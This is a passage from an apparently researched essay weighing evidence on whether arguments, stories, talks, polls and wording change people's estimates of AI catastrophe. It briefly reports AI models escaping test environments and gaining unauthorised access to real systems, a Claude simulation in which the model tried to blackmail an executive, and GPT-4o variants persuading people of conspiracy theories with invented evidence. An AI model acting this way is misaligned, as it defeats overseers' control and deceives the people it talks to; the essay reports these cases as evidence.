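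A second problem is that the participants were readers of Alexander's blog, whom he described as "heavily selected for liking my writing". Another commenter wondered whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the study. Most participants did not know who had written their essay, but all of them knew whose blog they were on, and many would have known that Alexander took the danger seriously. He had tried to limit demand effects by asking only half of the sample for a rating beforehand, and the two halves changed in the same way. This addresses the concern that people remembered their first answer and deliberately gave a higher one, but people who wanted to be agreeable could have given a high rating without remembering an earlier one.

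They were also unusually well informed. Sixty per cent were at least pretty familiar with the debate, and only about 2 per cent had never heard of it. Those who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not reliably different from the average change. The experiment is also ten years old. Its participants found human-level AI this century one of the more doubtful steps in the argument, and a reader who now uses AI every day would start with a different view of that step.

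### A book, and a talk about it

The best-known attempt to persuade the general public is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and Soares is its president. In their argument for catastrophe, they stress that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. Part of the book makes the case through a fictional scenario.

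The book became a bestseller, and reviewers disagreed about it. The Guardian's reviewer took the argument seriously, while New Scientist ran its review under a headline saying that AI isn't going to kill us all. We can't tell from the sales or the reviews how many readers changed their minds, because people who buy a book with that title may well agree with it already, and professional reviewers are not typical readers.

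No randomised test of reading the whole book appears to have been published. Such a test would be hard to run because a book takes many hours to read, and most people who agree to read one for a study won't finish it. A researcher could send a free copy to a randomly chosen half of a large sample and question everyone two months later. The fair comparison would be between everyone who was sent the book and everyone who wasn't, since comparing only those who finished it would reintroduce self-selection. If the group sent the book gave a probability 2 percentage points higher on average, and 30 per cent of them had read it, the effect on those readers would be about 2 ÷ 0.3, or roughly 7 points. This assumes that the book had no effect on people who didn't read it, which might be wrong because seeing the title around the house for two months could also change their beliefs.

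The closest thing to a test is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of people who went to hear Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

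Among those 89, the mean probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The shifts were largest among those who knew least:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
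| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because they had the most to learn. Another possible explanation for some of the pattern in the table is that the survey measured familiarity only after the event. The more the talk surprised or moved people, the less they might think they had known beforehand. The apparent fall among experts is due to two people.

The averages are also rough, because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone moving from 59 to 61 per cent therefore counts as a 20-point rise, and someone moving from 41 to 59 per cent counts as no change.

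A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The paper reports odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward tendency, but those odds only rule out random movement. People could have moved up because of the argument, because they had spent an hour in a room where many others were already worried, or because they wanted to be polite to the speaker. The paper points out that anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please, but they do not remove it. Surveying a similar audience at a talk on another scientific subject would have helped to separate these explanations.

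Kestin and Soares also found that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and that people who raised their probability tended to become more confident. They take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but people swayed by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too.

The results also cover only people who chose to attend and then to answer both surveys. Forty others answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average shift among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4 points instead of 6. The result is fairly reliable for people interested enough to attend, but much less so for anyone else.

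Finally, Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. His involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper is open about most of its limitations, but it is a reason to have someone with no stake in the result repeat the study, preferably with a sceptical speaker on another night. A sceptic who spoke well might lower people's estimates by as much as Soares raised them, which would suggest that good talks change estimates whichever side they argue.

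### The warnings of September 2026

A warning in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. On the 7th or 8th (reports differ), Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving machines and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

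Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic agreed in public, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

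The polls began almost at once, with Public First questioning 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent called it significant and 26 per cent moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac reported by the end of the month that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

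Comparing the Politico poll with an earlier one does not show that the warnings frightened the country, because the two polls asked different people different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A little over three months later, in September, 63 per cent told Politico that the risk was at least moderate, a difference of 36 points. But a person who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction might well call the risk moderate, and would certainly not call extinction likely.

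A before-and-after comparison needs, at minimum, the same question from the same pollster, as in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4 points, so the rise could easily be sampling error. The headline's "new high" is accurate, but the series only goes back to March.

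When Quinnipiac repeated a question from March in September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from before. So the warnings had little or no visible effect on answers to the two questions that pollsters had asked in the same form earlier in the year. If the most widely read warning in the subject's history had transformed people's general view of AI, one or both of these figures should have jumped. But neither question is about catastrophe, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about what AI does to daily life.

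Even a clear jump would not show that the warnings had caused it, because other things happened in the same months. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. On the Tuesday after Coxon's resignation became news, OpenAI briefed reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Anyone who became more worried in September may have been reacting to any of these. The break-outs would be a better reason for worry than a resignation, because they are evidence of how the models behave.

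In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) had already reported that concern was continuing to rise. If concern was rising by a point a month anyway, one point of any increase between August and September would have happened without Coxon. Estimating that trend requires several earlier polls, not just a single August figure.

Britain had a similar episode three years earlier. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5 per cent chose robots or AI in the first year. In 2023, that share rose by 10 points after many leading figures in the field signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. This is a stronger comparison than anything from September 2026, because the question stayed the same for years and is about extinction. But ChatGPT had also appeared shortly before,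 and millions of people had tried it, so the poll can't separate the effect of the experts' warnings from the effect of seeing what AI could do.

News can also change who answers a poll. Andrew Gelman and colleagues showed that much of the apparent swing against Barack Obama after his first debate in 2012 came from his discouraged supporters becoming less willing to respond. A week of frightening AI news could instead make worried people more willing to respond, without changing how willing indifferent people are. Weighting the sample by age, sex and party would not fully correct for this, because worried and indifferent people can be the same age and sex and support the same party.

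In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. Comparing them with those who hadn't is weak evidence of whether the reports changed beliefs, because people choose what news to follow. It would be better to question the same people several times, starting before the news broke, and see whether those who later heard the warnings changed their beliefs more than those who didn't. Even then, the difference would mean little unless the two groups' beliefs had been changing at the same rate before the news.

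If the September warnings did change minds, the number itself is unlikely to have been the reason. Nolan points out that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for a catastrophe from losing control of AI, close to Hubinger's figure. That survey had been public for years. In September, far more people heard the estimate, from employees of a company building the technology, just after its models had escaped from a test.

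## Does telling the danger as a story make it more believable?

Stories can change what people believe, but it is much less clear that they work better than a plain statement of the same case. Nobody seems to have tested this with a story about AI catastrophe, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on other topics.

Many people had seen AI in films long before they used it. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 per cent had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed objected to the dominance of takeover and salvation stories, and wanted more stories about ordinary uses such as cleaning and care for the elderly. But people also learn about AI from the news, and Kelley and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times that found more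 optimistic than pessimistic coverage of AI over the years.

### Absorption and imagination

One theory is that being absorbed in a story is itself persuasive. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption narrative transportation, a state in which attention, mental imagery and emotion all focus on a story's events. A reader in this state is less aware of facts that contradict the story and raises fewer objections. The events feel more like personal experience, and the reader grows attached to the characters and may take on their beliefs. The reader can therefore come away believing what the story implies, even if nobody in it argues for it.

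In three of Green and Brock's experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall, then rated how absorbed they had been. Taking the three together, the more absorbed readers thought such violence more common and were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. Green and Brock also asked some of the students to mark anything that rang false, and the more absorbed ones marked less. Labelling the account as fiction instead of a newspaper report made no consistent difference. Readers who generalised from this one killing to psychiatric patients as a whole went well beyond the evidence.

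These results are correlations, and absorbed readers may differ from others in many ways, so in a fourth experiment Green and Brock tried to vary how absorbed readers became. Some students read a story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg as they would read for pleasure, while others searched it for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the story's message about loyalty and friendship averaged 4.50 among people who had not read it, 4.65 among those looking for difficult words and 4.86 among those reading normally. Normal reading therefore raised agreement by about a third of a point, and the word search removed more than half of that gain. The distracted students also remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for memory, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

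A story might also persuade readers who are not absorbed, by making an outcome easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. If an event seems unique, people instead try to think of a way it could happen. The event seems probable if they think of a convincing one, and nearly impossible if they don't. They suggested that an accidental nuclear war feels more likely just after watching a film about one, but did not test this.

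The same shortcut can produce scepticism. Tversky and Kahneman quote research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened may be making the same mistake.

### How detail can mislead

Every detail added to a story about the future makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, but can make it more convincing. The chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction error. In the 1983 forecasting experiment on US-Soviet relations, participants gave an average probability of 0.47 per cent when the question mentioned an invasion of Poland and 0.14 per cent when it didn't.

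The error is more common when one event seems to explain the other, as events in a good scenario often do. In another of the 1983 experiments, 58 per cent of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's age with a different man's heart attack, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake.

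Suppose a scenario has five steps, ending in catastrophe, and a reader gives each step an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. But because each step seems likely, the story may feel about 80 per cent likely. Adding a sixth 80 per cent step would lower the chance to 26 per cent, even if it made the story feel more complete. Catastrophe could still be more likely than this particular story, because it might happen in some other way.

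In a 2008 essay on cognitive biases, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warned people who worry about global risks to avoid this error. He also described the forecasting experiment in a blog post, *Conjunction Fallacy*. In the essay, he adds that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90 per cent likely, will all occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10 per cent likely, will occur. If the events are independent, the actual chances are about 48 and 52 per cent.

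Listing the routes to an outcome can have the opposite effect and make people's estimates too high. According to support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994, an event usually seems more probable when its description is "unpacked", meaning that it spells out the possibilities the event contains. Students in one of their studies put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 per cent.

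Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance might, when asked about each route separately, give 5 per cent each to runaway AI, an engineered pandemic, a war fought by machines and a dictator with an AI army. If only one of these can happen, the total is 20 per cent. The first answer may be too low because the person hadn't thought of some of the routes, or the second too high because 5 per cent felt like the least they could give to a named danger. Unpacking a danger into examples can also lower the estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave lower probabilities when the examples were unusual, so a campaigner who lists only exotic routes could make catastrophe seem less likely. Both sides can exploit these effects, since breaking the argument into many premises tends to produce a low number, while listing many routes tends to produce a high one.

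### Stories compared with plain messages

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television and radio. Stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one, enough to put the average audience member above about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The difference between stories and plain messages containing equivalent information was 0.008 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

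That second result is uncertain, because only 14 of the comparisons were of this kind, and not all measured beliefs. The data are compatible with stories being better or worse than plain messages by about a third of a standard deviation. Even if stories are no better, they could still have more influence. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. A film about AI will reach many people who would never open an essay on it.

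Research on health and environmental messages suggests that a story's effect depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised both intentions and people's sense of risk. If messages about AI work the same way, a story may do more to make people feel threatened or want to act than to change their stated probability of catastrophe.

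The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, found that stories had a small persuasive effect overall but no significant effect in print. Results from films therefore may not apply to written scenarios.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Supporters of autonomous weapons often blame science fiction for the public's dislike of them. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a politics website. They surveyed 1,000 Americans. Half said which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen and then answered questions about the weapons, while the other half answered the questions about the weapons first. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

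Neither the name nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the survey had reminded them of it first. Young and Carpenter concluded that opposition came more from legitimate fears about the weapons than from frightening language.

This is fairly good evidence that a scary label doesn't create opposition by itself. It is weaker evidence about the influence of films, because being reminded of a film is not the same as watching it. If decades of killer-robot films had made everyone more wary, they would have affected both halves of the sample equally, and the experiment would have found no difference between them. The link with heavy viewing doesn't show whether films change people's views either, since people choose what to watch. And a person can oppose autonomous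 weapons without expecting AI to end humanity.

Showing people fiction is a more direct test. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments on dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce people's trust in politics. So to learn whether a film makes people expect AI catastrophe, researchers have to measure that belief rather than infer it from the film's gloomy theme.

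### Stories about the reader's own life

AI can now help people write stories in which they are the main character. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in two experiments, one with 1,007 people on science funding and the other with 894 on satellite cybersecurity. Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe. Participants told the system about their lives and then spent six or seven minutes writing about, for example, a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, while a language model suggested how to continue.

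A second group read a story by experts on the same topic. A third used the same writing tool for something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which served as an interactive placebo. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story in standard deviations:

| Topic | Compared with | How close the issue felt | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Experts' story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
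| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Experts' story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The personal stories consistently made the issue feel closer to people's own lives, but their effect on policy support depended on the topic. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, the effects were also larger among people who knew little about the subject, much as newcomers' views shifted most at Soares's talk at Harvard. If settled opinions are harder to change, a personal story about AI catastrophe might have less effect now than before the warnings of September 2026.

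These results don't isolate the effect of presentation because the two groups considered different facts. The experts' story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured, while participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Participants also answered immediately afterwards, and the researchers measured how close the issues felt and which policies people supported, not how probable they thought the events were.

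Detail did not always help. It can make a story more vivid, but it also gives readers something specific to reject. Implausibility accounted for 37 per cent of the substantive complaints about the satellite stories, and one participant called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the other experiment, some people found that the 14-month wait made the problem easier to picture, while others didn't believe it.

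### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known story about AI catastrophe that is also presented as a forecast. A small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

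The authors said that writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and compared this to military war games. They also wanted to make predictions specific enough for others to dispute, and to check later. This is a good reason to include details, even though each one makes the story less likely to come true. A vague forecast is safer for the forecaster because nobody can show it was wrong.

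Critics objected to assumptions that are easy to miss while reading the story. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that in the story the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. The blogger titotal criticised the model behind the dates. In one version, the length of the tasks that AI can complete becomes infinite on a particular date, and titotal saw little evidence for such a curve. The single timeline also doesn't show the authors' uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median estimate at publication was 2028 rather than 2027.

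A vivid story may also make other outcomes harder to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this happens once people have thought of a specific scenario. The second ending may reduce this problem, but both endings assume the same rapid progress.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether *AI 2027* changes readers' stated probability of catastrophe. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it, which is evidence of its reach but not of its effect. Testing whether the story form matters would also require a plain report with the same content for comparison.

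That plain report would be difficult to write because the plot contains some of the argument. A list of premises may leave readers wondering why a company would hand its research to a system it doesn't fully trust. In *AI 2027*, the company does so because a Chinese rival is close behind, and removing that reason would weaken the argument as well as the story. A scenario can also show that a set of assumptions is consistent, or that one of them requires people to act in a way nobody would.

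A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Burdensome Details* made a similar point about the forecasters. Those who read about an invasion of Poland learned of a way for relations to break down that the others may not have considered, so they could reasonably give a higher probability. On this view, the others' mistake was a lack of imagination. This defence applies to the forecasters because each of them saw only one version of the question, but it doesn't apply to the students in the heart-attack experiment, who saw both options together and still chose the less probable one.

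*AI 2027* could give readers a good reason to raise their probability of catastrophe if it describes a route they had not considered. But it would be a mistake to think the story more probable than catastrophe overall, and researchers could check for this mistake by asking readers to estimate both. A plot can also make sense without being likely. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same opening chapters, but at most one of them can happen.

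## Do people respond to the argument or to the way it is put?

Small changes of wording seem to have little effect on what people think about AI. Changing a text's subject or evidence appears to matter more. But people who respond to a text's content may still not notice whether its reasoning is any good. In the experiments that test this most directly, misleading arguments often persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

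An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its presentation by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The studies that come closest to doing this use short texts, single sentences or subjects other than AI catastrophe, so each gives only part of the answer.

### Changing the wording

Critics often complain that journalists write about AI as if it were a person that thinks, decides and wants things. If this language misleads the public, removing it should change what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. Of the 815 participants, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers randomly gave each reader a version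 with human-like language or one without it. Both versions about language models said that nobody fully understands them, but the first referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the second to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it is good for society. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured the two versions having the same effect. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, about whether AI will match human teachers.

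An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between no effect and too little data. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if there were an effect with how probable they would be if there were none. This makes their finding more informative than a failure to detect a difference. But the result that matters most here, on losing control of AI among people who read about language models, was inconclusive.

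Human-like language also conveys part of the argument. Writing that a system "makes decisions" suggests that it has aims of its own, which is a premise of the argument for catastrophe. If the language had changed people's beliefs, they might have been responding to that premise rather than to the presentation.

The other 97 participants read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, these participants had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for social impact was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if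 they hadn't. For safety testing it was 37. The result was again inconclusive for losing control of AI, the measure closest to AI catastrophe.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They may be right, but the Doomsday packet can't show it, because it differed from the other packets in both substance and style. Its articles included lines such as "With the clock ticking, immediate, proactive measures are needed", and the researchers left the language unedited. A fairer test would add a second Doomsday packet with the same facts and arguments, written in the flat prose of a technical manual.

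The Doomsday result is also only a before-and-after comparison. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked one set of questions about safety testing beforehand and another afterwards. If people tended to answer the second set more gloomily, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever they had read. Subtracting the change among the 718 people who read the other packets would have removed most of this problem. The result on social impact is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

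### Changing the reasons

AI Impacts did roughly the opposite in its poll comparing boxes, sliders and buttons, using eleven texts with the same format but different arguments. Participants rated how compelling their text was from 1 to 5. After reading it, 20 per cent raised their probability of catastrophe, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

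One of the eleven texts was a control. Like the others, it opened as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the only claim that followed was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising probabilities, above two of the real arguments. On the face of it, the control worked about as well as several of the texts that gave a reason for fear.

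This is weak evidence. AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, which leaves about 45 for each text. In a group of that size, 20 per cent is nine people and 15 per cent is seven, so a couple of careless answers could change the ranking. The overall result could also be chance. Of the 500, roughly 100 moved up and 75 moved down, and if each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

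The ratings were hard to interpret too. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their probability of catastrophe from 26 per cent to zero. Some people may have been rating how clear or interesting a text was, and others whether they agreed with it.

The appeal to expert opinion was the least successful text at raising participants' probabilities of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that the median member of various expert groups often gives catastrophe a substantial chance, such as 0.4 to 5 per cent. But the median participant had started at 11 per cent. One reader of the poll's results pointed out that someone who had said 11 per cent and trusted the experts should have lowered their answer. If that is what happened, the text failed to raise probabilities because participants understood the argument.

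Others may have distrusted the experts. Readers of the forum LessWrong also found expert opinion the least compelling argument when *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared there. One reader explained in the comments that AI experts had a poor record of predicting AI, and that their forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded.

Listing counterarguments under each argument reversed the result. One argument is that AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals, and a counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. When the texts included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their probability, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in other rounds, more people raised their probability than lowered it.

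This reversal could be a sensible response, though one commenter found it embarrassing for humanity. Somebody who has seen *The Terminator* already knows roughly why a machine might be dangerous, but may never have heard a good reason to doubt it. For that person, only the counterargument is new. But the counterarguments always came at the bottom, so people may instead have gone along with whatever they read last. Putting the counterarguments first for half of the readers would help separate the two explanations. Before that, the reversal itself needs repeating, because the comparison included only 40 people and the versions with and without counterarguments ran in different rounds.

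A message-testing firm got a larger response when its script cited evidence instead of authority. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead cited a real incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. Engagious reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed the danger as fearmongering.

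The incident is a better reason for concern than an executive's opinion, so participants seem to have responded to the strength of the evidence. But the groups were small, each round had different people, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may by itself have made sceptics more receptive. Participants also rejected much of an optimistic script, including its claims of rapid gains in health and longevity. Engagious describes that script's arguments as weak, so its failure is little evidence of how people would respond to the best case for optimism.

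### Changing the subject

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in AI policy, tested 18 messages about different dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages also used different tactics, such as stressing the risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

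The method was best-worst choice, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages, and saw each message about three times on average. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than worst, and below zero if they pick it as worst more often. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call every danger very important.

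Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than the tactic, which supports the view that people respond more to what a message is about than to its style.

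The scores measure how appealing each message is, not whether people believe it. A person might put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent and still choose a message about jobs because they can imagine a petition saving jobs. The scores also depend on the other messages in the test. If the researchers had replaced the messages about children with three less appealing ones, existential risk would probably have scored higher without anyone becoming more afraid of it. The ranking also doesn't show whether any of the messages would lead people to act.

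Existential risk's last place also depends on only three messages, and one bad message can lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI being "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did badly, and without it the average would have been about zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, even though an AI-designed weapon is one way a catastrophe could happen. Perhaps people respond more to a danger they can picture, or the weapons messages were better written.

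Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result, including that people defend themselves against reminders of death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either process affects how people respond to messages about AI. They are also advocates, and their paper argues that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to win rules that would also guard against catastrophe. Their advocacy doesn't invalidate the ranking, but someone who isn't campaigning on the issue should repeat the message test, which ran before the warnings and escapes of summer 2026.

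### Do better reasons win?

To test whether people respond to good reasoning, researchers need to compare arguments of different quality about the same subject. Otherwise, they could mistake a preference for one subject over another for a response to good reasoning. Preferably, they should also know the right answer, which makes conspiracy theories convenient because most of them are false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI model that the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from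 0 to 100 before and after:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them. Discernment, the belief change from a sound argument minus the change from a flawed one, averaged close to zero.

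The case against a conspiracy theory was more persuasive in some ways than the case for it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Corrections were also effective. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation rebutted it. In a fourth experiment, with newer models, hearing the case against a theory had a large effect on what people were willing to post about it online, while hearing the case for it had little effect.

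Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds. In 15 per cent of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than the standard model. So false evidence was part of what had persuaded people, and they couldn't reliably spot it. They were responding to the argument, in the sense that the evidence, if real, would have been a good reason to believe the theory.

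Accurate claims can still mislead. For example, a speaker can mention a suspicious meeting and leave out its innocent explanation. In each of the first three experiments, when the model argued for the theories, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in them. Checking each claim in an argument is therefore not enough to show that its conclusion follows.

The number of claims also seems to matter. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts, so a lack of warmth and storytelling does not seem to explain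 why the AI models were more persuasive.

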